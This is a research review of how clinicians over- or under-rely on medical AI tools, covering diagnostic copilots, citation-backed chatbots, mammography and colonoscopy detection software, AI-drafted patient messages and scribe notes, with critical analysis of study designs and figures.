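Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured the effect of wrong AI advice in 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients, each played by an AI model. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it listened and produced diagnoses, but the doctor couldn't see them. The cases were deliberately difficult and the assistant made enough errors on them, so the researchers didn't plant any.

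When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of cases if the suggestion was visible and 39% if it was hidden. Without the hidden condition, all of the 56% would have looked like over-reliance, although about 70% of those matches might have happened anyway. The 17-point difference suggests some over-reliance but could also be due to chance.

It is unsurprising that the doctor and the assistant shared mistakes, because the assistant had access only to what the doctor and patient said. If the doctor failed to ask about a crucial symptom, neither had that information. When doctors check their own diagnosis against an AI's, agreement is weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct if both rely on the same incomplete conversation.

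Overall, the doctors did better with the assistant. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. However, the doctors without it couldn't look anything up, which made the comparison more favourable to the assistant than it would be in real practice. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

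### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many newer medical chatbots cite sources, partly so doctors can check the answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined how doctors use these citations. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook before answering a question, then lists the passages it used.

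Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Chanda and colleagues didn't warn them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The paper's counts imply that CORA had given a wrong answer in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, the physicians apparently abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given.

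The two reliance ratios were 64.3% (RAIR) and 64.6% (RSR). The physicians could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they often rejected good advice and followed bad advice.

Both ratios depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
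| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong but seemed to have a source supporting it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can be about the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a passage may be more dangerous than no source, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

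The percentages in the bottom row are based on only 23 and 25 decisions, so the true rates could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% for the 34.8% and 79% to 100% for the 92%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

It's also unclear what causes the difference. Chanda and colleagues had the physicians judge the sources after seeing CORA's answer, rather than randomly assigning supportive and unsupportive ones. Physicians who were already unsure of their own answer might be more willing to see support in a passage and to switch answers. The rating would then partly reflect that CORA's answer had persuaded them, rather than explain why. A better experiment would randomly pair right and wrong answers with sources that prove them, sources that only share their topic, or no sources. Chanda and colleagues recommend something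 similar.

Paying attention to the sources was still sensible. In cases where either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%) when a source seemed to support it. Switching was usually the right choice in these cases, and the 15 physicians who lost a correct answer were mostly unlucky. When no source seemed to support CORA, it was still right in 50 of 75 cases, yet the physicians usually refused to switch. They avoided 23 errors this way but kept 33 wrong answers.

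Based on the paper's counts, CORA was right in about 87.5% of all decisions, while the physicians were right in 82.6%. Physicians who always accepted CORA's answer would therefore have been right more often, but they would have lost all 48 of the correct answers that CORA contradicted, instead of the 17 they did lose.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more extreme case of under-reliance. In a trial with 50 US physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult vignettes and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers didn't measure why the physicians failed to benefit. The physicians may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that clashed with their first impression.

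Chanda's experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from CORA, because it had no group that only thought about the question a second time. Some people might have corrected themselves just by doing that. The physicians also had to rate every source before they could continue. Doctors in a clinic can ignore the sources, and a list of citations might then reassure them without being read.

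### Cancers that the software missed

Most of these experiments tested commission errors. Omission errors, in which clinicians miss something the software did not flag, have been a problem in radiology since long before current AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD), earlier software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, had disappointing results. People usually blame its technical limits, but according to AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane's team suspects that radiologists' behaviour also contributed, because they may have relied too much on the marks or let them override correct first readings.

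*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers are affected when modern software fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose mammograms on which the tool had made real mistakes, including 14 with a cancer that it had failed to mark and 14 healthy ones on which it had marked something.

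On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six). Since the same people read the same images both times, the drop is more direct evidence of harm than a comparison between right and wrong advice.

When the AI wrongly marked something on healthy women's scans, readers sent fewer of these women for further tests than they did without AI. Readers who simply did what the AI suggested would be expected to send more. They correctly cleared 21% of these cases without AI and 39% with it.

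AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) shows a normal mammogram on which the AI made three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 (scores ranged from 10 to 100). Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something suspicious on it without AI, and two did so with AI. One possible explanation is that a low score reassured readers about a spot that would otherwise have worried them.

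But readers may just have been more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round. That would explain both results, since they would miss more cancers and also clear more healthy women. Everyone read without AI first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading. Randomizing the order would have helped. Results for the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would also help, because a general reluctance should have lowered detection there too.

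*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) notes among the study's limitations that the readers had little experience with this kind of AI. It's hard to say which way that biases the result. With practice, readers might learn that an unmarked scan can contain a cancer, or they might trust the tool more after months in which they noticed no missed cancers.

Even if readers detect fewer of the cancers that AI misses, they may detect more cancers overall. The tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this test because of how the researchers selected the cases. If it missed one in ten in practice, a fall of 32 percentage points in detection of those cancers would mean about three more missed in every 100. The tool would make up for this if its marks raised detection of the other 90 by about four percentage points. The large Swedish trial, in which AI-supported reading found more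 cancers than standard reading, suggests that gains of this kind can outweigh the losses, though women whose cancers the AI misses could still be worse off.

### What vignettes cannot show

The same calculation applies to almost every experiment with planted errors. In Jabbour's trial, standard AI predictions without explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and biased ones lowered it by 11.3. If these effects stayed the same, AI without explanations would improve accuracy on average as long as fewer than about one case in five got a biased prediction. If one in 20 did, accuracy would rise by about two points. If half did, as in the trial, it would fall by about four.

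However, the effects would probably change with the error rate. Doctors may become suspicious if they meet errors constantly, and stop looking for them if they hardly ever meet one. The experiments used high error rates because testing a realistic one would take too long. If an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases, a doctor would have to judge about 600 cases to encounter 12 errors, the number that Dratsch's team included in 40. The experiments therefore provide the least evidence about long shifts with a reliable system, where complacency should be worst.

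Participants also know that they are in an experiment and that no patient will suffer from a mistake, which could make them less careful than usual. Gaube and colleagues accept that their online format may have had this effect, though some of their participants diagnosed every case correctly. But participants also have no waiting room full of patients, and an editorial on Jabbour's trial warned that time pressure would make errors from automation bias worse. Nobody knows whether the lack of consequences or the lack of time pressure influences participants more.

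A vignette also limits what a careful doctor can do. The doctor has only the information the researchers included and can't press on the patient's abdomen, order another test or wait a day to see whether the fever goes down. Doctors usually discover a wrong diagnosis in these ways, so in this respect vignettes may exaggerate how often bad advice would lead to harm.

Some experiments come closer to real work. The doctors in Cusacovich's experiment had to question their patients. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians examined a mannequin in a simulated intensive care unit, and a researcher playing the bedside nurse asked them what to prescribe. Simulations like these are about as realistic as these experiments can get, because planting errors in the care of real patients would be unethical.

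Even in those experiments, the participant decides alone. A hospital patient usually meets several clinicians, any of whom might notice an error or pass it on. In the shoulder case, neither the emergency doctor nor the surgeon questioned the radiologist's report. An experiment on doctors working alone can't measure how often colleagues catch such a mistake, or how often they trust it more because another doctor has signed the report.

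## Measurements of how closely clinicians look and read

Some researchers have directly measured how closely clinicians look and read, because accuracy is a poor measure of thoroughness. They track clinicians' eye movements, or compare AI-drafted messages and notes with the versions clinicians send or sign.

### How eye tracking works

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so a radiologist has to look at many parts of a scan to examine it closely. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an eye tracker that sits in front of the screen. Two infrared lights shine on the radiologist's eyes, a camera captures the reflections, and a computer calculates where on the screen the radiologist is looking.

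The eyes move in quick jumps, and researchers call the pauses between them fixations. Breast fixation coverage is the percentage of the breast's area on the image that lies close to at least one fixation. In the main study of mammograms, "close" meant within 2.5 degrees of visual angle. At a reading distance of 60 cm, each fixation would cover a circle about 5 cm wide on the screen.

Coverage measures how widely someone searched, which is only part of thoroughness. A radiologist can notice something odd at the edge of their vision, or look straight at a tumour without recognising it.

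### Mammograms

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 breast radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, with and without AI. Half of the women had cancer. The AI system put each examination in a risk category and, when the radiologist clicked a button, marked suspicious regions with scores from 1 to 100.

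| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Cancers detected | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time per examination | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Breast fixation coverage | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

The changes in overall accuracy, coverage and time spent on the cancer were statistically significant. The others could be due to chance.

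In one mammography study, radiologists looked closely at about a seventh less of the breast when they used AI. Gommers and colleagues write that the radiologists "examined the images less comprehensively" (quoted in Hall, 2025, *Mammography Study*). This is some of the most direct evidence that AI makes clinicians search less, but the radiologists didn't read any faster with AI, and they were more accurate.

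Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and there is a good case for that. Even without AI, these experienced radiologists looked closely at only about a ninth of the breast, so reading a mammogram well doesn't require looking closely at all of it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* shows two examples. With AI, coverage fell from 12.3% to 9.2% on a healthy woman's mammogram, and from 8.5% to 6.3% on that of a woman with cancer. The decisions were correct in both examples, with and without AI.

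The less reassuring possibility is that radiologists stopped looking where the AI had marked nothing. Average accuracy could still rise if they did. A narrower search might explain why readers in Taib and colleagues' study found fewer of the cancers their software failed to mark. To find out, researchers would need to compare coverage on the cancers the AI missed. If the AI in Gommers's experiment missed one in ten, only seven or eight of the 75 cancers would be useful for this comparison.

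Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who wrote an editorial on the experiment, was more concerned about how common cancer was in it. Half the women in the experiment had cancer, compared with about 0.4%, or one in 250, in North American screening. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. A radiologist who expects to find something in every other mammogram has a good reason to keep searching after a low AI score, but may have much less reason in ordinary screening. Using AI to remove half of the normal cases beforehand wouldn't change this much, because it would raise the share with cancer only to about 0.8%.

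Wolfe also thought the radiologists could have trusted the AI more. It was more accurate alone than they were with its help, and at one setting it would have flagged all 75 cancers while clearing half of the healthy women. He suggested that software might one day let radiologists skip a quarter or a third of screening cases. Coverage would be zero for those women, but this might still be good care. However, 75 cancers are too few to show that it would be safe, because an AI system that misses 4% of cancers would still have about a one in 20 chance of catching all 75.

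### Chest X-rays and colonoscopy videos

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study of chest X-rays, found that radiologists searched more widely with AI. Three radiologists read 180 X-rays, some of which had boxes marking suspected tumours. They were told that the boxes came from an AI system that was right 80% of the time, but the researchers had arranged the boxes to match that figure. At least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same X-rays without boxes.

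When a box correctly marked a tumour, the radiologists' eyes reached the tumour 1.3 seconds sooner than without the box. The radiologists then spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray as a whole, and their coverage of the lungs rose by 10.5 percentage points. Matsumoto and colleagues call this pattern "find fast, verify thoroughly".

However, all three radiologists read with the boxes first. By the second round they may have been bored, or quicker because they were used to the task, and either could make the boxes seem to encourage a longer search. Results for individual radiologists also cast doubt on how thorough the checking was:

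| Without boxes → with boxes | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours found when a box marked them (of 96) | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| Tumours found when the X-ray had no box (of 12) | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
| Healthy X-rays correctly cleared despite a false box (of 12) | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |
| Typical lung coverage when a box marked the tumour | 68% → 86% | 47% → 53% | 62% → 74% |

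Radiologist 2 followed the boxes almost everywhere, including where they were wrong. Yet this radiologist's coverage also went up slightly, so coverage alone would suggest that the boxes made all three radiologists more careful. The main eye-tracking results come only from X-rays with correct boxes. Radiologist 2 may have searched much less when there was no box and searching mattered most.

Researchers have also tracked the eyes of endoscopists, who pass a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can draw a box around a suspected polyp on the screen. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* (Sivananthan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reviews three experiments with such boxes. In one, nine trainees watched colonoscopy clips with boxes around every polyp. They looked at 93% of the polyps, compared with 81% without boxes.

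Another experiment used a commercial product and included its false alarms. Seventeen people watched 29 videos, and their eyes travelled about 7% less far when the boxes were visible. The reduction was 11% in the videos with false alarms, which seem to have contained no polyp, so people looking straight at the polyp may not fully explain the effect.

Whether that matters depends on where they stopped looking. One study of 18 endoscopists found that those who looked more at the edges of the picture tended to find more polyps, although a smaller and older study found the opposite. The distance someone's eyes travel doesn't show which parts of the screen they neglected. People watching a recording also can't steer the camera, and an endoscopist who doesn't move it to see behind a fold of the bowel will miss a polyp there however closely they watch the screen.

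### Errors in drafted messages

Most research on how closely clinicians read AI-written text relies on what they change. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained a serious mistake. One misspelt a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

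At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four mistakes, and only one doctor caught them all. Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four edited each draft but left the mistake in. Editing a message is therefore poor evidence that a doctor has checked its medical content.

Nineteen of the doctors found the drafts helpful, and 15 thought they were safe to use. Some might also have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis if they had written their replies from scratch, but the experiment had no group without drafts to show how many.

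AI systems make similar mistakes without researchers planting them. In an earlier test of GPT-4, 7.1% of its draft replies could have put the patient at risk if sent unedited, usually because they didn't tell the patient to get help urgently, according to Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*. Doctors' edited replies were also more like the AI drafts than like replies doctors wrote themselves. The drafts may have influenced what doctors thought, or doctors may just have seen no reason to rewrite an acceptable answer.

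Leaving an AI draft unchanged can be the right decision. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Each question received one answer written from scratch and one made by editing a draft from GPT-4o. The surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts that they could edit directly. Other surgeons in the group, who didn't know which answers involved AI, still rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. They judged seven of the AI-assisted answers harmful, compared with 14 of the others.

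The surgeons probably read most of the drafts they did not edit. They spent an average of 28 seconds on each draft overall and 50 seconds on each one they edited, which works out to about 21 seconds for each unedited one. The drafts were roughly 60 words long, which most people can read in about 15 seconds.

Surgeons who read a draft didn't always correct it. One would have advised waiting two weeks after surgery before hair washing, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because the answer was "not completely wrong". If his own advice was better, this was over-reliance that closer reading wouldn't have prevented, because he had already noticed the difference.

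### Messages in everyday use

In normal work, clinicians can reject an AI draft altogether, and they often do. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. The clinicians started from the AI draft 58% of the time, but kept a substantial part of it in about a quarter of all replies.

When clinicians kept a substantial part of the AI draft, they typically took 53 seconds between opening the patient's message and starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds when they started from a blank page. They then spent less time writing, so the total was about the same. The longer reading time does not necessarily show greater care, because they had a draft to read as well as the message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports a similar pattern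 in an American study, where doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying.

Doctors may spend longer editing an AI reply to a patient than they would need to write one themselves, according to an analysis of 146,000 patient conversations described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). If so, a busy doctor who starts from a draft has a strong incentive to edit it less than it needs.

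Clinicians seem to filter out bad AI drafts of messages to patients. At Stanford, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an LLM to look for errors in 1,570 drafts. It found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded.

Chen and colleagues also suspect that doctors miss subtle omissions more easily than obvious mistakes. For example, failures to tell a patient to seek more urgent care were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. But the difference was only 1.1 percentage points, and the LLM found 36 errors in the used drafts, so one or two errors could account for it. The LLM's error labels also differed from a physician's for half of the 100 messages that both assessed.

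### Visit notes

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied 31 physicians who tried one at the University of California, Davis. In the 960 notes with editing data, physicians typically changed 9% of the words, though individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

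The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors and found none in 68% of them. They therefore edited many notes that had no errors, perhaps to suit their own style. Leaving a note unedited isn't necessarily a sign of neglect. More worryingly, 5.3% of the rated drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm. If editing were unrelated to whether a note contained an error, about eight notes in every 1,000 would have had a serious error and no edits. The real number could be lower if physicians noticed the worst errors, or higher because they rated drafts of their own visits and couldn't report errors they overlooked.

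Few clinicians seem to accept everything in an AI draft. At the University of California, Irvine, Cho, Guo and colleagues counted everyday and medical terms in 71,173 sections of AI drafts and final notes (*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, 2026). Of 207 clinicians with enough notes to analyse, only four left these terms unchanged in every section. Another 28 changed so much that they had probably restructured whole drafts.

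The content of the edits is better evidence of careful reading than the amount. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits from the same health system. Forty per cent involved tests or procedures, 30% symptoms and 27% medication. Far fewer concerned wording or tone. Someone who changes "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to "500 mg" has read that line and thought about it. But the sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, and the researchers didn't count the errors that remained after editing.

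Clinicians also edit notes for reasons other than correcting mistakes. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians. Some had corrected serious errors, such as a spouse's transplant recorded as the patient's own. Others had added detail so that the hospital could bill for the visit, or changed a firm diagnosis to a "likely" one to protect themselves legally.

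Clinicians often edit AI-drafted notes to add information the AI was not given. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 visits documented with a commercial scribe and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the AI's input supported. For example, a doctor might add a test result that nobody mentioned aloud. Several of the researchers work for Abridge, which makes AI scribes. The finding suggests that clinicians still contribute their own knowledge to the note, but also that heavy editing can reflect gaps in the AI's input as much as careful checking.

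Clinicians can add text to an AI draft without removing false statements from it. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, clinicians added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. They may have had little to delete, or they may have read the drafts mainly to find what was missing. By contrast, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) counted about 216,000 deleted sentences in 62,811 sections of notes, or more than three per section.

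### Connecting thoroughness to harm

Looking or editing less does not by itself mean worse care, as the large Swedish screening trial showed. There is also evidence that reviewing poor drafts is valuable. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation, cites research on speech-recognition notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A hospital that stopped reviewing notes like those would put patients at risk.

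To find out whether less checking harms patients, researchers need to measure how closely clinicians check and what errors they make in the same cases, especially where the AI is wrong. For mammograms, they could track radiologists' eye movements when the software has failed to mark a cancer. For visit notes, they could compare the recording of the consultation with both the draft and the signed version, and count the draft's errors that remain in the signed version. Taylor and colleagues recommend checking drafts against transcripts in this way.

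Such studies would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If 5.3% of drafts contained a serious error and clinicians caught nine in ten of these, researchers who checked 1,000 signed notes would find only about five serious errors. That is too few to show whether the clinicians who edit least let the most errors through.

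## Evidence from clinics that use AI every day

Most experiments with clinicians last hours or weeks, but a clinician may work with the same AI system for years. In that time, they could learn from it, search less carefully or lose skills. Studies of working clinics address three questions: how well clinicians perform with AI, how well they perform without it once they are used to it, and what they do when it is wrong. The same hospital can have good results on one question and poor results on another.

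### Colonoscopies in Poland before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how well experienced doctors found growths in the bowel without AI after using it had become routine. They used the adenoma detection rate, which is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They also counted cancers. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, write that patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, probably because the rate reflects how carefully the doctor inspects the bowel. The rate is therefore a rough measure of thoroughness, at least when no software is pointing out growths.

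Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps. They were part of a trial in which the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months or so before the software arrived with those done on days without it in the following three months. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

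When these doctors worked without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69). If the doctors were missing adenomas they would once have found, the change left about one patient in 17 with an undetected adenoma.

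The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy both before and after AI arrived. Advanced adenomas are more dangerous because they are larger or more abnormal. The doctors also found six cancers before AI arrived and eight afterwards. But these numbers are so small that it is hard to rule out even a halving in the detection of advanced adenomas.

### Other changes that winter

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*,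 Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that this extra work may have left doctors rushed or tired.

However, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than these figures suggest, because the new patients partly replaced screening patients, whom the study didn't count. The change in patients could matter more than the workload. People who had been on a waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas than those the clinics had seen first. But the later group also included more men (45%, up from 38%), who have more adenomas than women. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients in each period had come for a colonoscopy.

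Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the centres randomly assigned all the later patients to a colonoscopy without AI. She also points out that the endoscopists' detection rates were below the US target of 35%, so the results may not apply to American doctors.

On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, about three percentage points less than before they had AI, though this difference could be due to chance. This raises another doubt, because AI usually increases detection. In a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials cited by Zhou, doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. If deskilling explains the Polish results, it was severe enough to cancel out AI's help even while doctors were using it. A change in patients or working conditions would also explain why detection was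 lower on days with and without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues think their results may instead cast doubt on the randomised trials. Doctors who are used to AI may perform worse than normal in a trial's comparison group, where they work without it, and this would make AI look more helpful than it is. In Poland, a comparison that started after AI arrived would have shown an improvement from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it, but left out the 28.4% that doctors had reached before AI arrived. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

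The fall was also uneven. From the paper's counts, detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre and from 29.4% to 21.0% at another, but only from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9% at the other two. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a difference that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the centres with the highest rates may have had an unusually good autumn and then returned to normal. That could explain some of the differences between centres, but it explains the overall fall less well, because the researchers didn't select these centres for having a good autumn.

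### Lost skill or reduced vigilance?

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less vigilant without losing any skill. Less vigilant doctors can still recognise an adenoma but don't search as hard for one, perhaps because they are used to waiting for the software to mark it. Their vigilance might return as soon as they are reminded that the AI is off, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

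Three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. Osmani suspects they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues use the word "deskilling" in their title, but they explain the result by saying that doctors who over-rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. This sounds more like reduced vigilance than lost skill. The researchers didn't measure motivation, focus or felt responsibility, so the study is not evidence that AI makes doctors feel less responsible.

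They also had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. A shorter withdrawal time would have suggested that doctors were searching less. If doctors had taken as long as before and still found fewer adenomas, a loss of skill or a change in patients would have been more plausible.

Another possibility is that doctors shifted their attention to other parts of the job. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, call this "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots polyps, doctors may practise spotting them less and concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. They also write that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening,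 which is too strong a claim because Budzyń and colleagues didn't show that the doctors had improved at anything else.

In their published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating" and say that better studies must determine whether the effect is real.

### Newer results from Norway and Japan

A lasting loss of skill should still be visible after doctors stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, with 13 Norwegian endoscopists who performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were relatively inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and the other six had done more.

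Pedersen and colleagues counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian and Polish percentages below aren't directly comparable. The relevant comparison is the change across each row.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
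| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors' unaided detection did not change significantly after they used AI. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. This is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but a small one remains possible. The study didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so doctors may also have become worse at finding those.

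The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention and so had little chance to become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors benefited from AI, and their unaided detection was higher afterwards than at the start, but this increase disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. These doctors also had well over a year of extra practice by then, which might have hidden a loss of skill.

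Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. On this view, using AI might reduce unaided detection, but the effect would fade after doctors stop using it, which would fit reduced vigilance better than deskilling.

However, a Japanese study found no decline in doctors' detection without AI, even while they were still using AI in other colonoscopies. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, where doctors performed colonoscopies both with and without it over three years. Doctors who had started with high detection rates seemed to improve without AI. But as in Norway, the extra practice might have hidden some harm from AI.

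Henry and East noticed a more worrying difference in the Japanese data, where doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI but only 0.7% with it. Henry and East suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths, causing them to miss dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura says that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and that AI mainly helps with smaller, subtler growths. He thinks unmeasured differences between the two groups of patients are a more likely explanation.

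Okumura's explanation is plausible, because a doctor is unlikely to overlook many growths of that size. But in his reply he reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. With 2,356 patients in each group, that would be 1.3% and 0.7%, so the figures need clarifying. Even by these counts, doctors found almost twice as many cancers without AI. If this was because the groups had different kinds of patients, comparisons of adenoma detection between them are unreliable too.

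None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to use AI or never use it, which would be the best way to test for deskilling. There is also little evidence about beginners. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. Its priority for further research is how using AI affects these doctors' later performance without it.

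### How much would worse unaided performance matter?

How much a decline matters depends on how often doctors work without AI. Suppose AI raises detection by eight percentage points when it is on, as in the 44 trials, and that dependence on it lowers detection by six points when it is off, as in Poland. A clinic would then find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than about 43% of colonoscopies. If it used AI in 95%, overall detection would rise by about seven points. Polish clinics that ran AI only on alternate days were therefore unusually exposed to any harm from working without it.

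Rare failures can still be serious if they affect many patients at once. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives the example of a cyberattack that suddenly takes AI away from doctors who are used to it.

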